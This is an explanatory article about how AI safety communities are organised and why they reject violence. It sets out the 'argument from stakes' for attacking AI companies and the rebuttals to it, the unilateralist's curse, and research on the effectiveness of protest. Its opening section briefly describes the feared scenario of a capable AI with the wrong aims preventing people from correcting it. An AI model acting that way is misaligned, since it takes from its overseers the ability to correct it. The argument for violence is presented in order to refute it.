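# Norms against violence in AI safety communities, and how they respond when a member drifts towards it

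## Which communities are meant, and what do they count as violence?

The AI safety community is a loose network of researchers, forum users, funders and activists who work to prevent catastrophe from advanced artificial intelligence. It has no formal membership or central organisation. Nearly everyone in it uses ordinary means such as technical research, essays, lobbying and marches. Since 2022, however, a few people in or near the community have become dangerous to others or been accused of violent attacks. These cases have raised the question of whether the community needs an explicit norm against violence. Such a norm would be a shared expectation, written or unwritten, that members will not use, threaten or encourage violence, with some penalty for those who do.

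A belief about existential risk holds the network together. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The usual argument is that AI companies are trying to build systems that outperform people at most intellectual work, and nobody yet knows how to make sure that such a system will pursue the aims its makers intended. A system with the wrong aims and far more ability than any human might prevent people from correcting it, which would make the mistake permanent. Estimates of how likely this is vary enormously, and some people inside AI companies share the worry. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%, and in September 2026 campaigners took that warning to Downing Street, according to IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026). Others in the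 community expect extinction unless somebody makes a heroic effort to stop it.

### Research organisations, forums and social scenes

The research organisations are the easiest to describe because they are employers, so people join by getting hired and leave when the job ends. The Center for AI Safety is the nonprofit behind a May 2023 statement on AI risk that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, backed. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*, from November 2025, describes how the center hired the podcast host John Sherman as director of public engagement that year, then quickly parted ways with him after it emerged that he had once called burning down AI labs the "proper reaction" to the risk. Funders have less influence, but they can stop paying. The largest in the field is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which is also Transformer's main funder.

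Much of the community's debate takes place on two public websites, LessWrong and the EA Forum. Anyone can read them or open an account. Moderators can delete posts and ban accounts, but they cannot stop a banned person from reading the sites or continuing elsewhere.

The rationalist community grew up around LessWrong and the San Francisco Bay Area, and much early concern about AI took shape there. Brennan's *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* traces the community to *The Sequences*, a long series of essays by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky on how to think more clearly. Brennan is a rationalist who interviewed friends and acquaintances, so the account is unusually candid but may be partial. Newcomers typically read the essays, and some go on to attend a meetup, take a workshop or move into a shared house. Nobody has to admit them. Lightcone Infrastructure, the company that runs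 LessWrong, can turn people away from the conference centre it also runs, and a household can refuse a tenant, but neither can make someone stop being a rationalist. Outsiders tend to take Yudkowsky for the leader, but by Brennan's account he has kept his distance from community-building. New groups don't need anyone's permission to form. Brennan reckons that the community has hosted perhaps half a dozen small groups with very strange beliefs, most of which did no harm comparable to that done by the one that became notorious.

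Effective altruism is a movement that overlaps with this scene and supplies much of AI safety's money. Its members try to work out, using evidence and argument, how to do the most good with their careers and donations. It has more institutions than the rationalists, including the EA Global conferences, whose organisers choose among applicants. The organisers can turn someone away from a conference, but that person can still call themselves an effective altruist, and no one has the authority to say otherwise.

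### The protest groups

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023. The group wants a worldwide halt to the development of the most capable AI systems until people know how to build them safely and under democratic control. It has grown, and a PauseAI rally on 21 November 2026 drew around 1,000 people, according to *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026). Almost all its workers are volunteers. An international body, PauseAI Global, runs the website and shared infrastructure. National groups, which typically have their own legal entity, handle national strategy, lobbying and the coaching of local communities.

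People can join PauseAI in two ways. Anyone can join its server on Discord, a chat platform, and PauseAI lists "Anyone can contribute" and "Transparency by default" among its values. People who want to work on its projects sign up as volunteers. According to PauseAI, someone from the onboarding team then invites them to a one-to-one call and steers them towards a local group or a team. Each team has a leader and a private channel. Moderators can ban people from the server, team leaders decide who works with them, and PauseAI Global can withdraw a chapter's licence to use the name.

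PauseAI US, a separate organisation led by Holly Elmore, appoints people more deliberately. It recruits the heads of its local groups by application, for a role of five to ten hours a week, and looks for volunteers who know something about AI governance. Elmore told Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, that the group vets its volunteers and keeps tight control of its message. The similar names confuse even insiders, and journalists and police officers are unlikely to be better at telling the groups apart. In *Best way to start a local group*, a post on LessWrong, a past PauseAI volunteer describes applying to start a chapter and realising only afterwards that the application had gone to PauseAI US.

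Stop AI grew out of a disagreement over tactics. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter had both taken part in PauseAI and wanted to break the law in nonviolent protests. "I kicked them out," Elmore told Goldman. In 2024 the two men founded Stop AI, which became known for blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices. Anyone could post on its public forum, and its moderators told at least one newcomer that talk of violence would get him banned. By April 2026 five people led the group jointly, and it said that it had removed both founders in 2025. So even founders can be expelled, but expulsion has limits, since the people Elmore expelled started an organisation over which she had no say.

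Stop AI is also hard to place in any single community. Its supporters share the fear of catastrophe but have treated the rest of AI safety as an opponent. In February 2025, one of them climbed on stage at an EA Global conference and shouted abuse at the speaker and the audience. People who hold effective altruists in contempt give little weight to the rules effective altruists adopt. ControlAI, at the other edge of the community, organises no demonstrations and focuses on members of parliament. The AI safety community's norms do not reach campaigners with different worries who now march on the same streets. For example, Extinction Rebellion, an environmental movement, helped to bring hundreds of people to central London on 5 December 2026, partly over the growth of data centres.

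### Four degrees of belonging

These four invented people have different ties to a protest movement. Marta runs a city chapter of a protest group. She speaks to reporters for it, holds its passwords and decides who gets into the organisers' chat. Tom filled in a form, had a video call with an organiser and now spends his Saturdays handing out leaflets for Marta. Priya has posted a few dozen comments in two years on an open chat server, where nobody has ever heard her voice. Owen only reads. He knows the essays well but has never posted or written to anyone, and no one in the movement knows he exists.

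Marta is a member by any definition, and the public will reasonably connect what she does with the group. If she became dangerous, her colleagues would be in an awkward position, because she controls the process for removing people. Tom is a member in the ordinary sense. At least one organiser has spoken to him, somebody might notice if he changed, and the chapter can drop him. Priya is a member only of the server, in the software's sense of the word. The moderators know only what she has typed there, and if they ban her, they will no longer see what she writes.

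Owen belongs to no group, so nobody can expel him. The community can influence him only through what its writers publish. His situation is realistic. Brennan reports that Maximilian Snyder, whom prosecutors accuse of killing a witness in a case against several Zizians, seems to have had little contact with Ziz, the group's alleged leader, beyond reading her blog.

After the April 2026 attack on Altman's home, PauseAI and Stop AI both said that the accused man had never been a member, though he had posted in the open online spaces of both. The groups meant that they had not chosen him or given him a role, while their critics were pointing to his participation online. Denying that he was a member doesn't settle what he read or wrote in those spaces, or whether anyone should have noticed.

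The degrees also overlap, especially in groups that value openness. Ben and Severin, two volunteers who ran letter-writing sessions over the PauseAI Discord, encouraged others to organise similar events there. Someone who organises one is doing a volunteer's work, perhaps before anyone has vetted them.

### Violence and its neighbours

In the narrow sense, violence is unlawful force against people. A threat is a statement or act that leads people to expect such force. It can do harm even if the speaker never meant to carry it out. In November 2025, OpenAI told staff at its headquarters to shelter in place after callers reported a threat, and no attack followed.

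Some groups count property damage as violence and others do not, so groups that all promise "nonviolence" may disagree about what that rules out. The narrow definition excludes smashing a camera at an empty building site but includes setting fire to an occupied house, whatever the arsonist meant to hit, because there are people inside.

Civil disobedience means openly breaking a law without violence, usually accepting arrest, to press a political demand. In February 2025, police arrested three Stop AI protesters, including Reichstadter, for blocking OpenAI's doors. Blocking a door may be a crime, but it involves no force against anyone so long as nobody pushes or grabs. In November 2026, police arrested four people at a protest outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters, according to KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026). An arrest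 alone does not show that anyone used violence or that a court would find a crime.

Some drastic protests fall under none of these headings. On 2 December 2026, a 22-year-old was on the tenth day of a hunger strike outside the same building. A hunger striker endangers himself but uses no force against anyone else. In *From hunger strikes to human barricades*, Pho (2026) remarks on the gap between the movement's talk of apocalypse and its openness to drastic measures. Both measures in the title are nonviolent.

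Lawful force is the hardest of these terms to distinguish from violence, and it causes the most trouble in argument. It is force that a state uses or threatens under publicly known rules, for instance to enforce a law or a treaty. PauseAI US campaigns for a global treaty against building AI smarter than humans, and such a treaty would probably need enforcement, in the last resort by police or soldiers. Someone can consistently support that enforcement and reject every private attack. Critics of the movement sometimes conflate lawful force with violence. The writer Émile Torres, a prominent critic of effective altruism who supported Stop AI, warned in 2025 that people in the AI safety community might start discussing "the use of force, military strikes, or targeted killings". A military strike under a treaty whose terms everyone can read would be lawful force, even if it were unwise, while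 a killing by a private person is violence. A secret assassination by a state agency is not lawful force either, because it isn't carried out under a publicly known rule.

Norms, written codes and laws differ mainly in who enforces them. Parliaments make laws, which police and courts enforce, and which bind both Marta and Owen. An organisation writes a code for the people it can sanction, so the code covers Marta and Tom, and Priya while she is on the server, but not Owen. A norm consists of what people expect of one another, and the penalty for breaking it may be no more than being ignored or not invited. The rationalist scene could have a strong norm against violence without any organisation able to write a code for it. Conversely, an organisation sometimes posts a code on its website that nobody acts on. Brennan suggests that rationalists should talk more about "ethical injunctions", things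 a person should not do even when they have a really good argument for doing them, such as murder. That is a proposal for a norm, which, unlike a code, might conceivably reach a reader whom no one has met.

### The three cases

- **2022–2025:** reporters link six deaths to the Zizians, a small group that came out of the rationalist scene; the alleged leader, Ziz LaSota, will represent herself in a federal gun case in Maryland, as Fenton (2026), in *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution*, reported on 12 November 2026.
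- **November 2025:** Sam Kirchner, co-founder of Stop AI, disappeared after allegedly assaulting a colleague and renouncing nonviolence; he was still missing in April 2026.
- **10 April 2026:** someone attacked Sam Altman's San Francisco home with a firebomb; Daniel Moreno-Gama, then 20, has pleaded not guilty to attempted murder and faced state and federal charges in July, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

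## If AI could kill everyone, why not use violence to stop it?

After a firebomb attack on Sam Altman's home in April 2026, Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser on AI, called it "the logical outcome" of the belief that superhuman AI would kill everyone, according to Political Bytes' *Tensions over AI reach new high after violent attacks* (2026). Nearly everyone in the AI safety community rejects that inference. But people who share the community's fears have also asked why violence doesn't follow, and answering them requires explaining the reasoning.

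### The argument from stakes

The argument has three premises:

1. If AI companies carry on as they are, AI will probably kill everyone.
2. Violence against the companies or their staff could lower the chance of that.
3. Saving everyone matters more than the harm to a few people.

The argument's conclusion is that violence is permissible, and perhaps even a duty. Its appeal comes from simple arithmetic. About eight billion people are alive today, so an act that cut the chance of extinction by one in a million would save 8,000 lives on average. Someone who decides by weighing lives, and who accepts the first two premises, will struggle to explain why causing one death to achieve this would not be justified.

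A LessWrong user asked why violence against AI labs is taboo. The user accepted that Yudkowsky didn't advocate violence but thought it was the logical conclusion of his worldview, and was thinking more of disruption, such as cyberattacks, than of physical force. Stronger arguments came up in the exchange that followed. One was that very few people are absolute pacifists. Most accept police forces and think it was right to fight Nazi Germany, so they should also accept force when the survival of the species is at stake. Another was that violence wouldn't have to stop AI for good, because a delay might be enough if it gave governments more time to negotiate.

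Readers made similar points under Yudkowsky's *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), an essay he published within days of the attack. One held that any act is legitimate if it really lowers the chance of doom, but added that this did not make violence the right answer now. Another asked what people should do when the law refuses to act, given how much technology companies can spend on politics. The bleakest version comes from a reader of the blogger nablatheta's *Terrorism is bad actually*. Someone who thinks a treaty hopeless and disaster close might turn to violence just to win another month or two of normal life for their family. (That reader saw more honour in refusing.)

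Many people who state the argument are critics who reject its conclusion. They reason that because violence would be monstrous, the belief that seems to lead to it must be false, or the people who profess it can't mean it. Yudkowsky replies that whether a machine could kill everyone doesn't depend on what somebody might do after coming to believe it. That answers the critics, but a frightened reader who starts from the belief and reasons towards violence needs to hear which premise is false.

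### How likely would extinction have to be?

The argument barely depends on the first premise, though that is the one critics of the AI safety community usually dispute. A 1% chance of extinction still amounts to 80 million expected deaths. Anyone who accepts the other two premises will reach the same conclusion at 1% as at 90%, so persuading a would-be attacker to lower their estimate from 90% to 1% wouldn't make anybody much safer.

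Certainty that AI will kill everyone weakens the case for violence, because an attack can't prevent something that is bound to happen. Anyone who wants to act must therefore believe there is some chance of survival, and one person replying to the LessWrong question asked where that chance would come from. If it comes mostly from governments reaching an agreement or companies taking the danger more seriously, an attack should be judged by its effect on those two things. Another person guessed in a reply that a very successful cyberattack might delay a company by a week and set diplomacy back by years.

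If high stakes justify violence against AI developers, they could also justify it against people who campaign to slow AI. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay wrote that without AI everyone reading it would be dead within a century, and that with AI they might not be. The commenter did not conclude that violence was justified, but someone else could reason that if advanced AI would end disease and ageing, people who delay it are responsible for a great many deaths. Each side could then justify attacking the other based on a forecast the other rejects.

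### Would an attack lower the risk?

Yudkowsky argues against the second premise in his essay. He first sorts dangerous products by whom they can hurt. If a product endangers only customers who know what they are buying, he would by default leave the matter to them and the company. Cigarette smoke reaches bystanders, so cities and countries can try different laws. A superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human, could kill people on the other side of the planet from its developer. A ban in one country therefore won't protect even that country if a datacentre in Iceland can legally continue the work, so the ban has to hold everywhere. An attack on one company would achieve less than a national ban and would fail for the same reason.

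He then argues that removing any one person or firm would change little. If Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, tried to shut it down, Google would replace him. If Google gave up AI research, its researchers would go to other companies. If a government ruined one AI company, the others would buy its chips. No single scientist has the missing idea either, because many people are looking for parts of the solution, and if one of them stopped, somebody else would find a different part a few months later.

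Yudkowsky thinks attacking AI companies wouldn't prevent human extinction. Protesters who stop one coal-fired power station reduce global warming a little, but he thinks closing down 5% of AI research would not save 5% of the population, because everyone would still die, only slightly later. He asks his critics whether a headline about his arrest for attacking an AI company's headquarters would convince them that superintelligence was never going to happen. He compares such violence to killing puppies to cure a child's cancer, which wouldn't work however desperate the parent was.

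He argues that an attack is useless and also does harm, because it frightens the public and drives away politicians whose help a treaty would need. He adds that nonviolent movements succeed more often than violent ones, a claim several of his readers doubted. He also points to people on the other side of the debate who had been goading AI safety supporters to prove their sincerity with violence. He tells any young reader who feels tempted that these people expect to gain from an attack.

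*Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy*, a LessWrong post, lists many more ways in which an attack could make extinction more likely. Frightened executives might hurry to finish building advanced AI. Governments might treat AI safety as a security matter and make decisions in secret, and China might refuse to deal with any movement it associated with violence. AI companies might shut out the employees most worried about the technology. These are plausible guesses, but the post offers no evidence for them. It also acknowledges leaving out the best case for violence, in case somebody quoted it out of context. Another user pointed out that people who favour terrorism are unlikely to join a public debate and correct anyone's mistakes.

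Some of the objections are good. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay, defending local campaigns rather than violence, argued that closing the leading laboratory might give the world months to pass laws or make technical progress. Another doubted that leading companies are so easy to replace, given how much Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk had spent trying to catch up with them. A commenter on the LessWrong post asked why it assumed that attackers would target researchers rather than equipment. Yudkowsky's puppy analogy was also criticized, since nobody thinks that puppies cause cancer, whereas a person tempted to attack an AI executive presumably believes that the executive is helping to cause the disaster.

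These objections show that Yudkowsky overstates his case a little. An attack could conceivably slow something down, and one commenter noted that "it doesn't help at all" is a stronger claim than "it does less good than the alternatives". But the argument from stakes works only if the total effect is good, including the effects on public opinion, on diplomacy and inside the companies, which follow whether the target is a person or a building. An attack could also raise the risk of extinction, and an increase of one in a million would kill 8,000 people on average. Nobody can measure a change that small or even tell which way it went, so the harm to the victim is the only part of the calculation that anyone can be sure of.

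### What if the law refuses to act?

Yudkowsky is not a pacifist. He cites the humorist P. J. O'Rourke's point that the state will fine people who refuse to pay taxes, jail them if they refuse to pay the fine, and shoot them if they try to escape. All law rests on force in this sense. But in a well-run state, people can learn the rules and avoid force by following them, because it comes from a few known sources, such as the national, state, county and city governments. They can't predict or avoid private violence in this way, because anyone might attack them for breaking a rule they had never heard of.

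The law Yudkowsky wants would gather the costly chips that train and run large AI systems into a limited number of datacentres under international supervision. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at his organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes to halt dangerous advances while letting people keep using today's safe applications. Such a law would give the state one new reason to use force against Altman, which he could avoid by not building a superintelligence. Yudkowsky wants him to face no other violence. He cites nuclear weapons as a precedent. In 1945 many people expected them to spread until somebody used them, and they built a coalition and an international system that greatly slowed the spread, rather than attacking the owners of uranium mines.

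In the sharpest reply in his comment thread, one commenter accepted that predictable punishment is better than vigilante justice, but saw no argument for associating the first with states and the second with everyone else. The commenter argued that when Parliament took up arms against Charles I, its claim to legitimacy rested on norms the king had violated. States can also punish unpredictably. A reader in Russia described laws so broad that everyone inevitably breaks one, which lets officials punish whomever they like, and said this had made the distinction hard to grasp at first.

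That charge is fair but limited. Yudkowsky restricts his claim to a "high-functioning ideal state" and says that not all countries are like that, so he has defended only force under rules that people can know and follow. He has not shown that everything a state does meets that description, or that no rebellion could. But this gap in his argument doesn't help justify an attack on an AI executive in California. Parliament could at least point to public norms that the king had broken, whereas a lone attacker has published no rules and gives the victim no way to comply.

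One commenter asked what to do if the law won't act. The answer in the thread was that anyone who can't win a vote in a legislature certainly can't win a fight with the American and Chinese armed forces, which would defend an industry they regard as vital. nablatheta gives a reason that doesn't depend on who would win. Everyone thinks their own cause is the most important one, many people have believed they were saving the world, and losing a political argument feels very much like the law refusing to act. If each of them took up arms whenever the law let them down, nobody could settle a dispute by argument any more.

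Arguments about institutions are unlikely to persuade someone who expects those institutions to be gone by next year. But a person can believe that time has run out and still keep the rule against violence. Yudkowsky, for example, wrote in 2023 that he did not expect governments to adopt his policy and that he expected everyone to die.

### The dispute over airstrikes

He made that admission while defending the TIME article that has caused him the most trouble. In March 2023, an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Yudkowsky explained in the article that he had refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. He wanted an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. If a country outside the ban built a forbidden cluster of chips, he wrote, the countries enforcing it should "be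 willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wanted them to put preventing extinction by AI above preventing a full nuclear exchange, and to accept some risk of such an exchange.

A reporter raised the article at a White House press briefing, and hostile readers soon recast it as a call to bomb datacentres, or to drop nuclear weapons on them. In notes added over the next two days, Yudkowsky answered that he had described how a treaty would work. He argued that a treaty has no effect without enforcement, and thought it more honest to say what enforcement might require. The nuclear risk he meant was that the country attacked might retaliate, and he still opposed any first use of nuclear weapons. He said he had also been blunt because wars can start when one country fails to understand what another will fight over.

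Yudkowsky's defence holds for the TIME article, but his critics had some basis in a podcast released in February 2023, in which he imagined a future where the United States and China agreed to use nuclear weapons against Russia if it built too large a cluster. He later withdrew the remark and apologised for it. When he complained in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* that people had invented a quotation about "nuking datacenters", a commenter brought up the podcast. Yudkowsky accuses those who misquote him of lying, but another commenter thought it more likely that many of them had relied on memory and never checked.

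The proposal also stretches the idea of lawful force. Treaties normally bind only the countries that sign them, and Yudkowsky concedes that bombing a country that never signed would be extraordinary. He cites Israel's 1981 strike on Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi reactor, as a precedent. The rule would at least be public, and a government could avoid being bombed by obeying it, but other countries would have made that rule.

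On the EA Forum, where the TIME article was discussed under the title *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, one critic said it was time to take seriously the rejection of naive utilitarianism, the habit of doing extreme things because their benefits seem to outweigh their costs. This criticism is more fundamental than the misquotations. The article accepts the third premise of the argument from stakes for governments, since it asks them to risk very many deaths to prevent more. Its supporters therefore can't consistently object to weighing lives as such, but they can say that no private person has the authority to weigh lives and act on the result.

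People are still arguing about the article. After the attack on Altman's home, the software engineer John Alioto told the podcast host Liron Shapira that Yudkowsky's words were violent rhetoric that had helped lead to this moment. Shapira answered that treating extinction as an urgent danger is different from calling for lawless violence. Shapira has the stronger argument based on the text alone, but reading the text can't settle whether such language still moves an unstable reader towards violence.

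### Why a fixed rule may beat good judgement

A rule against violence is needed because violence isn't always plainly useless, and someone could read all these objections and still conclude that this time is different. Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* addresses that kind of reasoning. He suggests that people who seize power usually believe they are doing it for everyone's good. We may have evolved this way because people who felt righteous while serving their own interests left more descendants. He calls this running on "corrupted hardware". If he's right, the feeling that a terrible act would be for the best is poor evidence that it would be.

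The remedy is a rule against murdering for the good of the tribe that applies even when murder would be good for the tribe. This sounds absurd, but a rule that forbade murder only when it merely seemed beneficial wouldn't stop people who are mistaken, because they would believe the benefit was real in their case. An exception for real emergencies would in practice exempt everyone who sincerely believes they are in one.

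Philosophers often test such rules with a runaway train that will kill five people unless someone pushes one innocent person into its path. Yudkowsky replies that no human can be as certain as the story requires, but he calls this reply a dodge, since life may force such choices on us. He keeps the prohibitions because people who drop them do so much harm, not because he thinks they are right in themselves, and he would not expect a society of well-calibrated AIs to need them. In another essay from 2008, he called such rules "ethical injunctions", and Brennan wants rationalists to talk about them more.

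Even without corrupted hardware, people who all want what is best for everyone can do harm if any one of them can take a drastic step alone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) describe this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. If most of the group judge the step harmful and one person judges it good, that person will take it. The most optimistic person therefore decides for the whole group, and in a large group that person is probably wrong. Their examples include Thomas Austin, a landowner who brought a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many others could have done the same, but only one person had to think that a few rabbits would do little harm.

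The mathematics is short. Suppose that the step really is harmful, and that each of *N* people has a probability *p* of wrongly judging it good. One person gets it right with probability 1 − *p*. If their mistakes are independent, all of them get it right with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*, and so

*P*(at least one gets it wrong) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

If each person in a community of 2,000 has a 0.1% chance of wrongly deciding that violence is justified, the chance that all of them get it right is 0.999 to the power of 2,000, or about 13.5%. That leaves a chance of about 86% that at least one gets it wrong, and on average two will. Halving each person's chance of error lowers the 86% only to 63%. To get it below 10%, each person's chance of error would have to be less than about one in 19,000.

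These inputs are invented, and deciding that violence is justified is far from carrying it out. People's mistakes also aren't independent. Those who read the same essays may go wrong together, which makes it more likely that nobody errs, but also more likely that several people do at once. Even so, a large community can't rely only on its members' judgement, however good it is.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. People can pool what they know before anyone acts. Someone who still wants to go ahead can ask why everyone else who could have acted has declined, and demand a much stronger case the larger that group is. Or people can keep their opinions but give up the right to act on them unilaterally, which Bostrom and colleagues sum up as "comply in action, defy in thought". One way to do this is to defer to existing law, if the law would prevent the problem when everyone obeyed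 it. This last approach suits a community that prizes independent thinking, because nobody has to change their estimate of the risk.

Under the principle, Daniel Ellsberg should not have leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, because most colleagues with access would presumably have voted against it. Many people are glad that he did. Bostrom and colleagues admit that lone dissenters may have done more good than harm over history, though they suspect that the successes are easier to remember. The curse also applies to milder protest as well as violence. In *Alistair's Shortform*, a discussion on the EA Forum, one participant used it to argue against blockading OpenAI's offices, and another asked whether the same went for fossil fuel companies. Killing is different because nobody can undo it and the law already forbids it.

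The same formula applies to AI companies. If several firms could build a dangerous system, the most optimistic one may build it, whatever the others think. Campaigners who therefore want a binding rule for companies have good reason to accept a binding rule against violence themselves.

### "It is wrong" or "it would not work"

Condemnations of violence after the April attack differed in whether they stressed morality, effectiveness or both. In *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026), Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, called the attack "utterly indefensible". *You can't trust violence*, a LessWrong post from the same month, warns that violence is not a realistic way to stop AI and would backfire. In *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that violence is immoral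 and ineffective, and would be immoral even if it were effective.

Yudkowsky led with effectiveness because he wanted an answer that would also reach readers who don't care whether an act is wicked. But this made some people on his own side uneasy. According to one commenter on his essay, when people asked whether he meant that terrorism would be fine if it worked, he said no and linked to his 2008 essay. The commenter thought that a long argument about whether terrorism works alarms ordinary people, who would expect a decent person just to say that it's wrong. A reader of nablatheta went further and called the moral reason the only real one.

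If a group's only objection to violence is that "it would not work", the objection holds only as long as that is true. If a series of attacks did slow AI development and the public didn't seem to mind, the group would have to drop its objection or find another one. Until then, any member may study the evidence and decide that violence would work, which is the situation that the unilateralist's curse describes. The commenter who called Yudkowsky's essay a cop-out asked him to say when violence would become justified, and anyone whose objection is purely strategic needs some answer to that.

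A group that says violence is wrong must accept that, in some imaginable case, its rule would forbid the one act that could save everyone. It also has to say which force it means. If all force is wrong, the group can't campaign for an enforceable treaty, so it needs to specify unlawful force against people. And if it admires those who resisted the Nazis, it should say that its rule applies where courts and elections still work. Yudkowsky leaves room for such an exception when he allows that one can make a case for John Brown, the American abolitionist who took up arms against slavery.

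A moral rule is harder to apply if it also covers encouraging violence. *Deontological bars should reference the actor's beliefs*, an EA Forum post, argues that an activist whose speech leads to violence has broken the rule only if they believed it probably would, because judging by results alone is "consequentialism in disguise". This standard is fairer to speakers, but it excuses careless ones who never thought about the risk.

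A group can also say that it doesn't trust anyone, itself included, to recognise a real exception. It would then keep its rule even if a particular attack looked likely to work, because the attack would look the same to someone who was mistaken. Only evidence that people judge such cases well could change its mind. This position is closest to Yudkowsky's view in 2008, though it takes longer to explain than either slogan. Mowshowitz's wording is shorter and serves most of the same purpose. If the practical reason stops being true, the moral one still applies, and until then the practical one may persuade someone who no longer accepts the moral one.

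## Does violence help or harm a cause?

When Yudkowsky wrote that nonviolent movements succeed more often than violent ones, a reader asked for the statistics. The best-known figures come from the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan. Members of Stop AI liked to cite their book. Other researchers ran experiments on how the public reacts to violent protest or studied how people voted after riots. Nearly all of this work concerns revolutions or mass protest, so it is only indirect evidence about the effects of one person's attack on an AI company.

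### Campaigns to overthrow a government

According to Harvard Gazette's *Why nonviolent resistance beats violent force in effecting social, political change* (2019), Chenoweth suspected in 2006 that only violence had ever brought about major political change, until a workshop prompted the idea of testing this. Over the next two years, Chenoweth and Stephan collected data on 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006 that sought to bring down a government or free a territory. They defined a campaign as a long series of organised actions against one target, so a single march or bombing didn't count. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2008), they reported that 53% of the nonviolent campaigns had succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones.

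They attribute the gap mainly to numbers and loyalty. More people will join a campaign that doesn't require them to fight, and a bigger campaign puts more pressure on a government. When soldiers attack unarmed crowds, the government's own supporters may change sides, but the government can easily justify shooting back at people with guns. Officials are also more willing to bargain with opponents who haven't killed their colleagues.

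In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, Chenoweth (2020) extended the count to 628 campaigns up to 2019. Of the 565 that had ended, about 51% of the nonviolent ones and 26% of the violent ones had succeeded. Both success rates have fallen since 2010, to under 34% for nonviolent campaigns and 8% for violent ones. Chenoweth thinks nonviolent campaigns have done worse partly because they draw smaller crowds. Their average peak participation fell from 2.7% of a country's population in the 1990s to 1.3% after 2010.

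All these figures are hard to interpret because movements choose their own tactics. A movement with wide support can hold mass protests, while one with little support may take up arms because it can't. Suppose that 100 popular movements each have a 60% chance of winning and 100 unpopular ones a 20% chance, whatever methods they use. If 80 of the popular movements and 20 of the unpopular ones choose nonviolence, then on average 52% of the nonviolent campaigns will win and 28% of the violent ones. That is almost the gap that Chenoweth found, even though tactics make no difference in this example. Chenoweth replies that nonviolent campaigns stay ahead after allowing for the type of regime, its repression and its military strength. But those are facts about the government, and they don't measure how popular the movement was to begin with.

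The way researchers classify campaigns is also a problem. The nonviolent group contains campaigns that relied "overwhelmingly" on nonviolent methods, so it can include some with rioting or even killing. For example, Chenoweth credits the fall of apartheid at least partly to civic action, but the African National Congress also had an armed wing. Waging Nonviolence (2017) reports Chenoweth's observation that more of the mainly nonviolent campaigns since 2010 have included people who destroy property, fight in the streets or use lethal force. The data may also omit small peaceful campaigns that fizzled out, since they are easier to overlook than failed insurgencies. That would make nonviolence look more successful than it is. Researchers also have to use some judgement to decide whether a government fell because of a campaign, and within a year of its peak.

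The comparison is still good evidence that mostly peaceful mass campaigns do better than armed rebellions, but it can't show how much damage one violent person does to a peaceful campaign.

### What the public thinks of violent protesters

Experiments avoid selection bias because the researcher decides which tactic each participant reads about. Participants read a news article about a peaceful or violent protest, real or invented, and then say how they feel about the cause. Seyed Nima Orazani and colleagues pooled such experiments in a 2021 meta-analysis. Nonviolent protest raised support by *d* = 0.25, while the estimate for violent protest was *d* = −0.04.

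The *d* is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely people's answers vary. On a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 28 points, an effect of 0.25 would be a rise of 7 points. The average person who had read about nonviolent protest would then be more favourable than about 60% of those who hadn't, compared with 50% if the article had no effect. This is a small effect, and the two groups' answers would mostly overlap.

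The experiments did not establish whether violence hurt the cause, helped it a little or made no difference. The 95% confidence interval for its effect, roughly the range of effects compatible with the data, runs from −0.19 to 0.12, or from a loss of about five points to a gain of about three on the same scale. Because that range includes zero, the result is not statistically significant. Violence still appears to be the worse choice, since even the top of the range is only about half the estimated benefit of nonviolence.

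A LessWrong commenter objected that this literature is biased, because nobody wants to write a paper saying that violent protests work and no reviewer wants to approve one. That may well be partly true, but a strong bias of this kind should have led to many published experiments showing clear harm, and the average effect is close to zero. Political scientists have also published findings favourable to rioters. The commenter also argued that successful violent groups may frighten people into keeping quiet, or into blaming the group's opponents for the disorder. This objection is harder to answer, because a questionnaire about a news article wouldn't detect either effect.

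Some experiments did find harm. In the three reported in *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements*, readers identified less with animal rights, Black Lives Matter and anti-Trump protesters who used extreme tactics, and so supported the cause less. Those tactics included blocking traffic and inflammatory rhetoric, so the result can be cited against blockades as well as firebombs. In a survey experiment with more than 5,000 people in 33 countries, described in Dahlum's *Moral Logics of Support for Nonviolent Resistance*, nonviolent movements won far more support than violent ones. People preferred nonviolence mostly because they believed it was morally better, and less because they thought it would work. If that is right, a movement that rejects violence only because it is ineffective may be giving the public the less persuasive reason.

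People are more forgiving of violence when peaceful methods have already failed. *Third Parties Are Supportive of Social Movement's Use of Violence* (Orazani, Wohl and Leidner, 2023) reports four experiments with about 460 participants each. In the first three, about invented movements in Bhutan and the United Kingdom, people were more willing to support violence if the movement had tried nonviolence first. In the fourth, about a real American movement, most of the effects disappeared when participants heard that the violence might happen near them. An attacker who says that politics has failed could therefore get some sympathy from people far away, but probably not from people nearby.

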